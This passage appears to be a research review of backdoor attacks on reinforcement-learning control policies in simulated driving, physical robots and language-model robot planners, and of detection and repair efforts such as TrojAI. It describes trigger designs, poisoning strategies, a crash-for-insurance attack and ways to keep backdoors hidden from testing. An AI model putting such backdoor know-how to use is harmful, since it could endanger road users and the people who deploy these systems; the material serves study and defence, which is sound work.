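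The study covers 45 combinations of robot, safe-RL method and frequency of triggered episodes, and 40 of them meet its conditions for both effectiveness and stealth. Some meet them very narrowly. In one case the average cost was 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it. The spreads given for these averages are 28.21 and 31.26. If they are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference over 100 episodes each is

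$$\sqrt{\frac{28.21^2+31.26^2}{100}}\approx 4.2,$$

about five times the difference itself. That result is no evidence of a working backdoor, although the larger gaps in the table are much more convincing.

Guo and colleagues report averages rather than an attack success rate, and individual episodes vary widely. For the point robot with RCPO, the cost averaged 45.89 with the trigger (spread 31.96) and 22.57 without it (spread 25.01). A fair number of triggered episodes therefore probably stayed under 25, and some ordinary episodes must have gone well over. An observer could not reliably tell from a single run whether the trigger was present.

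PNAct also needs many more triggered examples than the attacks on games do. Four of the five failures came at the lowest rate tested, one triggered episode in every 25. That is about 4 per cent of training, still 160 times the smallest share that worked in *TrojDRL*. The attacker here runs the training, so nobody else is checking for a high share of triggered episodes. An attacker who could only slip data into another company's training would have to worry that the company might notice.

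### Speed and distance as the trigger

The driving experiments produce more recognisable harm than those in Safety Gym, where a cost stands for danger in general. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a car trained with RL to prevent traffic jams. When people drive around a circular track and all try to keep the same speed, small variations in speed grow until some cars have to stop, even though nothing blocks the road. One automated car that drives smoothly can damp these variations for everyone.

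The simulated track was 230 metres long and had 21 vehicles, one of them automated. The policy received the position and speed of its own car and of the car in front, and controlled its own car's acceleration. Its reward was higher when all the cars drove near the desired speed and changed speed little. The clean version cleared the jam about 50 seconds after it was switched on.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain the genuine training data, retrain the policy and give the altered version to the user. They retrained the policy on 800 triggered examples and 80,000 ordinary ones. The trigger is a particular combination of the speed of the controlled car, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The attacker sets it off by driving the car in front and slowing down at the right moment, which leaves no sticker or other object for an investigator to find.

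In the congestion attack, the trigger makes the automated car brake sharply and then speed up again. Drivers behind it react late and brake harder. In the run Wang and colleagues describe, stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds after the trigger, and some cars came to a standstill. A clean policy in the same situation would have accelerated gently and caused no jam. The waves travel backwards, away from the car that started them, so the cause would be hard to trace. Wang and colleagues don't give a success rate for this attack.

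In what Wang and colleagues call the insurance attack, the attacker slows down and the automated car behind accelerates when it should brake, hitting the attacker's car. They chose this design because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault, so the attacker could claim compensation. In the run they describe, the cars collided about one second after the trigger. The reported speeds and acceleration imply an impact at roughly 9 kilometres an hour, which is enough to support a claim but much less severe than a motorway crash. Both cars then stopped and blocked the track.

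The insurance attack caused a crash in all 20 runs, each with random starting conditions. Here the attack success rate is the share of triggered runs that ended in a collision. With only 20 runs, the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The clean policy braked in response to the same manoeuvre and avoided the crash. The attack also worked on a two-lane track, where the crash blocked one lane and set off stop-and-go waves in the other.

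Without the trigger, the backdoored policy earned an average total reward of 468.198, about 0.2 per cent less than the clean policy's 469.210. The largest loss Wang and colleagues reported in any of their tests was 1 per cent. An ordinary test of traffic flow would probably not detect such a small difference.

The trigger might not stay hidden in real traffic. Wang and colleagues chose combinations of speed and distance close to those in the genuine data so that the poisoned examples would not stand out. But a trigger that resembles ordinary traffic is more likely to occur by chance. In a queue, for example, the car in front often slows down suddenly at close range. The comparison of rewards covers three starting times, with 400 seconds of driving after each. If each was a single run, that is only 20 minutes of driving, too little to show that ordinary traffic would not set off the trigger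 and cause a crash within the car's first week on the road.

### Other vehicles' movements as the trigger

A trigger made of a longer sequence of movements is less likely to occur by chance than one made of a single combination of speed and distance. Yu and Liu (2022) built sequence triggers in *Don't Watch Me*. Their driving policy has a memory, so it can respond to what another car has done over the last few steps as well as to the car's current position. This helps the policy drive, since a car that has just changed lanes may do so again, but it also lets an attacker hide a trigger in a sequence of ordinary manoeuvres.

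In one example, the attacker's car starts ahead of the victim in the next lane, moves in front of it, holds its speed for a moment, then moves back and slows down. Each manoeuvre is legal and common. The victim's policy reacts only if they come in the right order, at roughly the right speeds and at the right distance. The sequence takes no more than ten time steps.

Yu and Liu assume that the victim outsources training to the attacker, who can alter the data, control the training and change the rewards. For a limited number of steps after the trigger, the attacker rewards the policy for getting close to the vehicle ahead and for crashing. The replacement rewards are similar in size to the genuine ones, so a check for unusually large values would miss them. This backdoor aims for a crash with any nearby vehicle, whereas the insurance attack in *Stop-and-Go* always makes the car hit the one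 in front.

The tests covered a four-lane highway with 40 other vehicles, a two-way road where the car had to overtake into oncoming traffic, and a roundabout. Yu and Liu report that the attack succeeded more than 98.5 per cent of the time and that the backdoor changed the policy's ordinary performance by no more than 3.1 per cent. These figures do not show how many of the successes were collisions. The policy also chose among only five high-level actions, such as "turn left" and "slow down", which a separate controller turned into steering and throttle. Its task was therefore closer to those in *SleeperNets* than to continuous control.

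*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the coordinated movements of two cars as the backdoor's trigger. The target is offline RL, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded drives instead of its own trial and error. The attacker is a dishonest contractor hired to annotate those recordings. The contractor can add drives and change the recorded actions and rewards, but does not know which learning algorithm the developer uses and cannot control the training.

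The timing of two cars is hard to plan by hand, so Chen and colleagues automated it. They specified in temporal logic where each car should be and when, let simulated drivers attempt the manoeuvre, and scored how closely the cars' movements matched the description. If the score was too low, the program changed the starting positions and speeds and tried again. Chen and colleagues used temporal logic to define the trigger, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of logic to define what the robot should do.

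Chen and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the data and tested the backdoored policies in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The attacker's two cars had to avoid collisions and obviously aggressive driving so that they would not look suspicious to a witness. When the trigger appeared, the victim was supposed to swerve left. A run counted as a failure if the victim did not reach its destination safely. The results below are averages over 100 runs on the easiest map.

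| Movement of the two cars | Reward, no trigger | Reward, trigger | Failed runs, no trigger | Failed runs, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass the victim at the same time | 368.25 | 8.23 | 0% | 100% |
| One passes while the other overtakes | 359.65 | 15.39 | 0% | 100% |
| One brakes in front while the other overtakes | 385.25 | 130.98 | 0% | 90% |

A clean policy earned a reward of 388.06 and never failed. The backdoor therefore reduced the reward by between 1 and 7 per cent when no trigger was present. Zero failures in 100 runs rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

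The attack was less reliable in harder conditions. On the hardest map, the trigger with the braking car made 56 per cent of runs fail. The paper's tables swap some other results for the medium and hard maps, so the easy map is the better guide. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. On the easy map, one algorithm failed in 69 per cent of runs with the trigger and another in 90 per cent, although the second also failed in 33 per cent of runs without it. On one of the harder maps, the trigger made no difference to this weaker algorithm, which failed in 35 per cent of runs without the trigger and 31 per cent with it.

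Chen and colleagues also trained policies to brake suddenly instead of swerving, and between 81 and 100 per cent of triggered runs on the easy map failed. These failures may be much less serious than leaving the road, because a run also counts as a failure if the car stops and never reaches its destination. The danger from sudden braking depends on whether another vehicle is close behind.

When Chen and colleagues poisoned the data in the simplest way, the policy also misbehaved after movements that only resembled the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two. On the easy map, 89 to 100 per cent of these runs failed. Such a car would swerve off the road the first time another car overtook it, so ordinary testing would quickly expose the backdoor.

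They fixed this by adding examples in which the car drives correctly after movements similar to the trigger. The failure rate after such movements then fell to zero for the two-car pass on the easy map, and to between 9 and 13 per cent on the harder maps, which is no higher than those policies' ordinary failure rates. But the attacker had to add as many of these counterexamples as poisoned drives. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, that could mean supplying about a fifth of the data. An attacker who wants a trigger precise enough to stay hidden may therefore have to tamper with much more data, which makes the tampering easier to notice.

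### Attacks on other parts of the vehicle

Two recent attacks on vehicle software are easy to confuse with attacks on RL policies, but they target other components. *BADControl* (2026) concerns conventional low-level controllers, which carry out a movement after another part of the system has chosen it. *VillainNet* (2025) concerns driving networks that can switch between versions of themselves. A vehicle with a clean policy can therefore still have a backdoor elsewhere, but these results are not evidence about how easily an attacker can corrupt RL.

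### From the simulator to the road

All the driving policies received cleaner information than a real car would. In *Stop-and-Go*, the simulator supplied the exact speeds and positions of both cars. Yu and Liu's policy received the position, speed and heading of each visible vehicle. Chen and colleagues call their target end-to-end driving, which normally means computing steering and throttle directly from raw sensor data, but their policy received processed features from the simulator. A real car must estimate this information from cameras, radar or laser scans, and its estimates can be wrong or late.

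Sensing errors could hide the trigger, for instance if the car briefly loses sight of one of the two vehicles passing it, or make ordinary traffic look like the trigger and set off the backdoor by accident. The insurance attack worked from 20 different starting conditions, so its trigger tolerates some variation in traffic, but Wang and colleagues do not report a test with errors in the measured speeds or distances. The precise triggers that Chen and colleagues trained may be more fragile.

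The simulated cars also did whatever the policy told them, while a real car may have an independent safety layer. The insurance attack gives some idea of how much this could matter. When the trigger appeared, the gap was about 2.2 metres and the cars were closing at about 1.8 metres a second. The clean policy braked at about 3 metres per second squared. If the car in front keeps its speed, braking that hard removes the closing speed within

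$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{1.8^2}{2\times 3}\approx 0.54\text{ metres}.$$

A collision monitor could therefore have prevented the crash. Even if the backdoored policy had first accelerated for half a second, the same braking could still have stopped the car in time. This assumes that the monitor works at such low speeds and ignores the policy's commands. The monitor would help less against the congestion attack, because braking and then speeding up gently does not in itself risk a collision. A sudden swerve is also harder to correct than a failure to brake, especially with a barrier or another car alongside.

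The other drivers were simulated too, and in *Stop-and-Go* they all followed the same mathematical model of how people keep their distance. Real drivers might change lanes to avoid a car that behaves oddly, or react so late that a small jam leads to a second crash. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the harm.

In each experiment, the attacker already has the access the attack needs. Guo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yu and Liu all let the attacker train or retrain the policy. Such access is plausible if a company outsources training or downloads a finished model, but much less plausible if it trains its own policies and restricts who can change them.

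Jiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload a tampered simulator and wait for someone to use it. But their attack needs to alter the reward, and Rathbun and colleagues point out that in common robotics simulators the user's own code calculates the reward. This route would work only if the simulator also supplied the reward or the attacker also had access to the user's code.

Chen and colleagues argue most specifically that their attacker is realistic. Scale AI, an outside company, is credited with labelling well-known driving datasets such as nuScenes and PandaSet, and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk were used for another, BDD100K, so developers do let outsiders handle their data. But an annotator who draws boxes around cars and pedestrians cannot normally add new drives, rewrite the recorded steering and change the rewards. The experiment shows what could happen if a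 contractor could do all of this and the developer failed to check a large part of the data, but it did not test whether a contractor could get that much altered data past a developer's checks.

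## Tests on physical robots

In early 2026, two teams published tests of backdoored RL policies on real robots. One found that older attacks had far lower success rates on the robots than in games. The other filmed crashes but reported no success rate for them.

### A printed patch on the floor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small research robot that had to drive around fixed obstacles to a goal indoors. Its policy received a camera image and 36 distance readings from a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with a laser. The policy's commands did not go straight to the wheels. The robot's standard navigation software first limited the speed, smoothed out sudden changes and could brake to avoid a collision. If the policy asks for action $a_t$, the robot executes

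$$\tilde a_t = \mathcal C(a_t),$$

where $\mathcal C$ stands for this whole chain of checks. The attacker could neither alter it nor see how it worked.

The trigger was a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle. The patch changed the camera image, but the attacker could not change the LiDAR readings, so half of the policy's information still came from the obstacle. The backdoor was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight at the obstacle or stop. Here the attack success rate is the share of trials in which the robot did what the attacker chose after the patch came into view.

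Huang and colleagues call their attack DGBA. Instead of training the policy on one fixed pattern, they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make many variants of the patch. They then varied the size, brightness and viewing angle of these variants and covered parts of some. They inserted them only at the 5 per cent of training steps with the largest advantage, positive or negative. The advantage is the difference between the return that followed an action and the return the policy had expected:

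$$A_t=\hat R_t - V(o_t).$$

Steps with a large advantage change the policy most, so tampering with them has more effect than tampering with steps chosen at random.

For comparison, they trained policies with three older attacks: *TrojDRL*, *SleeperNets* and BadRL, a 2024 method that also concentrates on the most influential steps. All training took place in simulation, and all results below come from the real robot. PPO and TRPO are standard RL algorithms. Clean success is the share of patch-free trials in which the robot reached the goal without a collision.

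| Attack | PPO: clean success | PPO: attack success | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues do not report the number of trials behind any of these percentages, only that they repeated the runs with different starting orientations. The margin of error on the 83.5 per cent would be about 10 points either way with 50 trials and about 5 with 200. DGBA's lead over BadRL with PPO is large enough that a little over 20 trials of each would make chance an unlikely explanation. But a buyer would need roughly 1,700 runs of each policy to distinguish the two-point loss in clean success from chance, so this backdoor would be very hard to detect by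 counting successful deliveries.

Tampering with 10 per cent of training steps raised DGBA's success rate to 88.7 per cent. Tampering with 15 per cent raised it only to 89.4 per cent, while clean success fell to 81.6 per cent.

The attacker also needs more access than the threat model of Huang and colleagues suggests. In that model, the attacker can only insert triggered examples into a small part of the training data. But their method ranks steps by advantage, which the training program calculates, and adds the attacker's objective to the policy updates. A contractor who trains the policy could do both, though a supplier of a simulator normally could not.

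### Why the older attacks did worse

*TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets* succeed nearly every time in many video games, so 34.5 and 21.3 per cent look like a collapse. Huang and colleagues attribute it largely to the checks between the policy and the wheels, and call the effect attenuation. Smoothing shows how this could work. Suppose the software moves the wheels only a fifth of the way towards each new command:

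$$\tilde a_t = 0.8\,\tilde a_{t-1} + 0.2\,a_t .$$

If the policy suddenly commands a full turn and keeps doing so, the robot makes a fifth of that turn after one step and 89 per cent of it after ten. If the policy detects the trigger in only every other image, the robot would settle at about half of a full turn, which an observer might not count as the attacker's chosen behaviour.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. Huang and colleagues give no success rate for the same task in simulation and no result with the checks switched off. The apparent drop comes from comparing a navigating robot with an Atari game, so much of it may be due to the change of task.

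Results from Rathbun and colleagues support this suspicion. In their simulations, *SleeperNets* mostly failed on three robots with continuous controls, but it succeeded in 74.5 per cent of triggered states in a delivery task and 99.8 per cent in the intersection task. *TrojDRL*'s success rate ranged from 5.4 to 65.5 per cent across the five tasks. Huang and colleagues measure success differently, but both of their low PPO figures fall within the range that these attacks show in simulation alone.

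Follow-up tests by Huang and colleagues suggest that the camera mattered a great deal. When they replaced the generated patches with one fixed pattern, DGBA's success rate fell from 83.5 to 43.4 per cent. When they kept the generated patches but stopped varying their size, angle and lighting, it fell to 56.7 per cent. Neither change affected the checks on the robot's commands. Choosing the training steps at random, a change unrelated to the camera, also reduced the success rate, to 51.6 per cent.

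The LiDAR is another possible explanation. A policy that has learned to respond to a patch together with certain distance readings may not respond when the robot approaches from another angle, because the readings change. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason for using many patches. They did not test a policy without LiDAR, so they cannot say how much protection it gave.

### Foam in front of a depth camera

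Rathbun and colleagues tested their simulator attack, Daze, on two kinds of robot. The intersection task used the Turtlebot2, an older model from the same family as the robot Huang and colleagues used. In the other task, a larger Fetch research robot had to carry a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away without dropping it. The trigger was again a small piece of foam hanging in view, and the target action was to accelerate and turn left as sharply as possible.

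In simulation, the attack success rate was 92.3 per cent for the intersection and 93.2 per cent for the delivery task, averaged over five training runs and scored on 100 episodes. The results table lists both tasks under a real-world heading, but according to its caption, the scores come from simulation. The backdoored delivery policies earned 11 per cent less reward than clean ones when no trigger was present, and their results varied much more between training runs.

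The main evidence from the real robots is videos and the speeds recorded over two runs of each task. With the foam in view, the intersection robot drove forward and almost never turned. The appendix also plots speeds for the Fetch, which accelerated whether or not the foam was there. The Fetch steered both ways to keep the ball balanced when there was no foam, but turned left almost all the time when there was.

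The appendix also describes the videos. In one, the intersection robot begins to stop for the other robot but drives on into a collision when the trigger comes into view. In another, the Fetch immediately spins to the left, hits a wall and drops the ball. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a success rate on hardware. If two triggered runs both ended in a crash, the true success rate could still be as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The videos show that the backdoor can work on a real robot, but not that it works reliably.

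The test conditions favoured the attack. Rathbun and colleagues built the simulated and real rooms to nearly the same size and surrounded both with flat walls so that the background would not confuse the policy. They used depth cameras, which record distance instead of colour. A foam cross therefore has the same shape in the images whatever its colour, whereas the colours of a printed patch change with the light. Real depth images were noisier than simulated ones, and bright objects sometimes left blank areas in them, but they say the noise had little effect on the policies' performance.

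Rathbun and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first RL backdoor to trigger harmful behaviour in a real robot. The public dates don't clearly support this, because Huang and colleagues' preprint appeared about a month earlier. However, Rathbun and colleagues submitted their paper through OpenReview, a peer-review site, and may have done so before it became public. Neither paper cites the other. It is safer to credit both teams, and to limit the claim to RL, because other researchers had already demonstrated backdoors on real robots that run on language and vision models.

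### Robots that follow instructions in words

Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, and the most widely reported physical demonstration of a backdoor used one of these. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked the planner, the part of the robot that turns a request into a list of steps. The planner was a large language model on a central server, and the attacker could not change it. But each robot also had a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that adapts the general model to a particular job such as kitchen work, and the attacker planted the backdoor there. The training used example plans and involved no RL.

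The physical robot was an arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a model hand on a table in front of it. When the experimenters asked it to serve an apple and added the made-up word "herical", the planner produced six steps. The first five were reasonable: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife and grab it. The sixth was to cut the model hand, which the robot did. Popular Science and Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* both give the trigger as "CF", so the team may have filmed more than one version.

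Al Nahian and colleagues report attack success rates of 97.3 to 100 per cent across seven language models, but these rates cover only the written plans. A trial counted as a success if the plan contained every harmful step, whether or not a robot could have carried them out. They also describe a demonstration on hardware but give no success rate for it.

A word is also much easier to deliver than a patch, because it reaches the planner as the same text every time, with no lighting or viewing angle to distort it. But the attacker has to get the word into the instruction, which is harder if only the owner talks to the robot. The team also trained planners with 10 or 20 trigger words at once, which could make the backdoor easy to discover. With ten words chosen by hand, other words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6 per cent of the time. This fell to 2.5 per cent when an optimization program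 chose the trigger words.

Gadget reports a team member's view that an attacker needs only to know the application and the design of the model. The paper makes the stronger assumption that the attacker either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to the process that tunes it.

Vision-language-action models combine the planner and the controller. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements directly, so they are closer to the policies in the RL studies. The models in the next two studies learned by copying recorded demonstrations, without rewards.

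*AttackVLA* (2025) is the most useful of these studies for comparing simulation with reality, because it tests the same base model in both and reports 200 trials on a real Franka robot arm. One backdoor, TabVLA, was designed to make the arm freeze. With a visual trigger, it succeeded in 94 per cent of simulated trials but only 20 per cent of real ones. The other, BackdoorVLA, was designed to make the arm carry out a whole task the attacker chose, such as putting fried chicken on a plate instead of in the bin. It succeeded in 48 per cent of simulated trials and 50 per cent of real ones.

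The gap between simulation and hardware therefore varies between attacks, so no fixed correction can be applied to published figures. TabVLA's trigger was a red dot added to the image in simulation and a real blue cube in the laboratory. BackdoorVLA used the cube together with a trigger phrase, and the phrase reached the model unchanged. In simulation, the phrase alone worked better than either an object alone or the two together. This may explain why BackdoorVLA's success rate did not fall on the real arm, although *AttackVLA* does not report a physical test of the phrase alone.

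Even without a trigger, the arm with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed its proper task in only 60 per cent of trials. *AttackVLA* points out that a robot's ordinary failures make an attack look more effective than it is if the attack is judged successful whenever the robot fails its task. If a robot fails 40 per cent of the time anyway, an attack that had no effect would score 40 per cent.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count success this way in *State Backdoor* and report a rate of over 90 per cent on five real tasks with a small robot arm. Their trigger is the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task. They chose it because changes in light or background do not affect joint readings, which avoids the problem that Huang and colleagues had to overcome through training. A clean policy may also fail from an unfamiliar starting position, so the relevant figure is how much more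 often the backdoored policy fails from the same position. The attacker, who the paper suggests could be a maintenance technician, has to tamper with the training data and later set the arm's starting position. Someone with that much access to a robot could damage it in simpler ways, but a slightly unusual starting position would leave less evidence.

### From slow robots to cars

The two RL studies show that a backdoor learned in simulation can still work on a robot with a real camera and real motors. Neither study flew a drone, and no one appears to have published a test of an RL backdoor in a full-size vehicle, though a manufacturer or a government laboratory could have run one privately. Any success rate for cars would be a guess, but some differences between cars and the tested robots would make an attack easier and others would make it harder.

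Higher speed makes the trigger harder to deliver because the camera records fewer images of it. Huang and colleagues' camera took 22 to 24 images a second. A robot that moves at 0.2 metres a second and sees the patch for the last two metres of its approach records more than 200 images of it. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in 0.14 seconds, so the same camera would record about three. With the smoothing in the earlier example, three steps would produce just under half of the turn that the policy commanded, which could be more than enough to cause a crash at that speed.

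A car would normally see a trigger from further away, so the trigger would have to be larger. In training, the patch filled about a fifth of the image's width. If a car's camera has a 60-degree field of view, an object ten metres away would have to be over two metres wide to fill that much of the image. A policy that receives sharper images might respond to something smaller. A trigger made of other cars' movements would avoid the problem, but nobody has tested one on hardware.

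A safety layer, on the other hand, has an easier job on a slow robot. At 0.2 metres a second, even gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared stops the robot within 2 centimetres. A car at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{13.9^2}{2\times 7}\approx 14\text{ metres},$$

plus whatever distance it covers before the brakes respond. Its collision monitor has to decide much earlier, with less certain information, and every false alarm means hard braking in traffic.

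Huang and colleagues kept collision avoidance and emergency braking on throughout, yet their published images include a run in which the robot drives forward into an obstacle. That run is more worrying than the study's overall success rate. If a robot that needs almost no distance to stop can still hit an obstacle, an engineer cannot assume that adding a collision monitor to a car will prevent crashes. But Huang and colleagues give one success rate for all four behaviours, so a robot that merely stops counts the same as one that crashes. Without a separate count of collisions, readers cannot tell whether the safety checks failed once or routinely.

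The laboratories were also much simpler than a road. Huang and colleagues' obstacles never moved, and Rathbun and colleagues matched their simulator to a single walled room. A driving policy must handle rain, glare and crowded streets, so its developers train it on far more varied scenes. That variety could weaken a backdoor by teaching the policy to ignore odd objects, but it could also strengthen one if the attacker's trigger appears in all those scenes, since varied training images raised DGBA's success from 56.7 to 83.5 per cent.

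## Trials of detection and repair

A company that buys a trained policy can inspect it for backdoors before putting it in a machine. The largest independent trial of this kind of inspection was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Research teams wrote detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had never seen, some of which contained a backdoor. Reese and colleagues cover 26 rounds of these tests in the programme's final report. The detectors examined finished models without access to their training, as a buyer usually must.

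Most of the successful detectors used weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network. It is fast, and it works best on small networks when the detector has clean and backdoored examples to learn from. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion runs the network and works backwards from the bad behaviour to the trigger. In its simplest form, the detector looks for a small change $\delta$ that produces the same output $y$ on many different inputs $x$:

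$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\ell$ measures how far its output is from $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. A clean sign classifier should need a large change before it reads every sign as a speed limit, but a backdoored one may need only a sticker. The search takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what kind of change to search for, and a search over stickers will not find a trigger that consists of a sequence of lane changes.

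### Results on control policies

The programme's analysts examined three rounds that used RL policies. NIST and its partners trained the policies, so they knew which ones had a backdoor.

| Round | Task | Trigger | Policies | Qualifying detectors | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Lava World (August 2023) | Cross a grid without stepping in lava | Five lava squares in the shape of a cross | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
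| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | Remember an object and find its match | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) | Drive a wheeled robot to a target around an obstacle | Other moving objects in formation | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

The Safety Gymnasium round is the closest to driving. The simulated robot controlled its left and right wheels separately and used a simulated laser scanner to sense the target, the obstacle and several wandering objects. When the wandering objects moved into a formation, such as flanking or tailing the robot, a backdoored policy drove the robot at the obstacle instead of the target.

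ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An average of 0.950 is very good, but a buyer has to decide whether one particular policy is backdoored.

The eight detectors each classified the 80 policies, and about 573 of the 640 classifications, or 90 per cent, were right. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time on both clean and backdoored policies, and one in 1,000 policies on the market has a backdoor. Among 1,000 policies, it would flag about 100 clean ones and probably the backdoored one, so a flagged policy would have less than a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. A flag would justify a closer look, but a maker could hardly reject every flagged policy.

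The average of 0.950 also leaves out every detector that did not reach a minimum score. In each round the evaluators gave the teams labelled example models, though in some later rounds they gave only one clean and one backdoored model. Someone who buys a driving policy would rarely have a backdoored version of it to test a detector on.

Detection was less accurate for policies that did their task better. The detectors were right 84.5 per cent of the time on policies that succeeded in at least 98.5 per cent of runs in the first of two test environments, and 93.9 per cent of the time on the rest. Reese and colleagues do not explain this, but they suggest that some backdoored models in a round on malware classifiers were hard to catch because they behaved too much like clean ones. The same could be true here. A policy that has not fully learned to separate its normal and triggered behaviour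 may drive a little oddly even without the trigger, which a detector could notice. Better training would remove the oddness. This would fit the *SleeperNets* theorems, in which the best backdoored policy performs no worse at its ordinary task.

The 640 verdicts are weaker evidence for the pattern than 640 independent verdicts would be. They cover only 80 policies, 37 in the high-success group and 43 in the other, and the eight detectors may well make the same mistakes on the same policy. If they always erred together, chance could easily produce a gap of nine points. The Colorful Memory round shows a similar gap, with 85.4 per cent accuracy on policies that earned more reward and 94.9 per cent on those that earned less, but the second figure comes from only eight policies. If the pattern is real, detectors are less accurate on the policies that buyers are most likely to receive, because a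 maker will choose the policy that performs best.

In the Safety Gymnasium round, the detectors were also less accurate on deeper networks. They were right 94.7 per cent of the time on policies with few layers and 84.4 per cent of the time on policies with more. The networks in a car are likely to be far larger than either.

### Poor transfer and false alarms

NIST also ran detectors on rounds they were not written for, but only among three rounds of image classifiers from 2020 and 2021, because most detectors would not run on another kind of model. One team's detector did well on the last of these rounds and poorly on the two before it. Another team's detectors did well on the last round and one earlier round, and reasonably on the other, so transfer improved with effort. Reese and colleagues still conclude that a technique that works for one type of AI often fails for another. They report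 no similar test between RL tasks, so these results don't show whether a detector tuned on a small simulated robot would work on a car.

Detectors did much worse on large language models, which now plan the actions of some robots. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following models, every detector scored a ROC-AUC below 0.6, not far above guessing.

Natural Trojans caused some of the false alarms, because a detector that finds one may report an attack that never happened. Reese and colleagues say that the programme overcame this problem by using statistical tests and probing clean models for natural Trojans, but they also list a reliable way of telling natural from planted Trojans as future research. The second statement seems more reliable, since they describe false alarms as a persistent challenge throughout the programme.

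For a vehicle maker, the mistake may matter less than the term "false alarm" implies. If a car swerves whenever a certain shadow crosses the road, the maker has to fix the fault whether or not anyone planted it. The cause matters more for what the maker does next. A planted backdoor means investigating the suppliers and everything else they delivered, while a natural Trojan calls for better training data.

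### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI later added tests of repair. To score a repair of a classifier, the programme used a measure called fidelity, which rewards weakening the attack and penalizes any loss of ordinary accuracy:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}} .$$

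The attack success rate (ASR) is here the share of triggered images to which the model gives the attacker's label. A repair that cuts the ASR from 100 to 10 per cent, while accuracy falls from 90 to 81 per cent, scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

One of the better methods used a second network to correct the internal signals of the first. On street-sign classifiers, it left the triggers working 7 per cent of the time and kept accuracy on clean images at 96 per cent. Deleting suspicious connections instead left the triggers working 24 per cent of the time and cut that accuracy to 71 per cent. But the correcting network was trained on 288 sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and it needed 300 clean reference images. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the triggers' success rate from 18 to 29 per cent.

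Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem, because a defender can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that nothing is left. They define fidelity only for classifiers and language models. A definition for control policies would have to replace accuracy with reward and, for safe RL, also include cost.

### Defences built for reinforcement learning

A buyer who can't remove a backdoor can try to stop the trigger from reaching it. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The defender estimates the range of patterns that make up ordinary observations and strips out everything else before the policy receives the image. If $P$ is the matrix that does the stripping and the trigger adds $\delta$ to an observation $o$, then

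$$P(o+\delta)=Po+P\delta=Po \quad\text{whenever } P\delta=0 .$$

The policy then receives the same input with or without the trigger, and nobody has to know what the trigger looks like. The guarantee depends on $P\delta=0$, so the trigger must have nothing in common with ordinary scenes. The triggers in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* are rare combinations of ordinary conditions, so this defence would not remove them. That paper's own defence monitors the signals inside the policy network while the machine runs. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *BehaviorGuard* that this monitoring raises an alarm but does not correct the action.

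Other defences search for the trigger and then retrain the policy. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) was written for contests between two agents, in which the opponent's movements can be the trigger. It looks for opponent behaviour that makes the policy's total reward abnormally low, then trains the policy to forget its response. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) turns the search into a planning problem. It reverses the sign of the policy's reward,

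$$r_t^{(-)}=-R(s_t,a_t,a_t^{\text{opp}}),$$

and plans the opponent's actions $a_t^{\text{opp}}$ so as to earn as much of this reversed reward as possible. Once it has found a harmful sequence, it plans the policy's own moves so as to avoid the trap.

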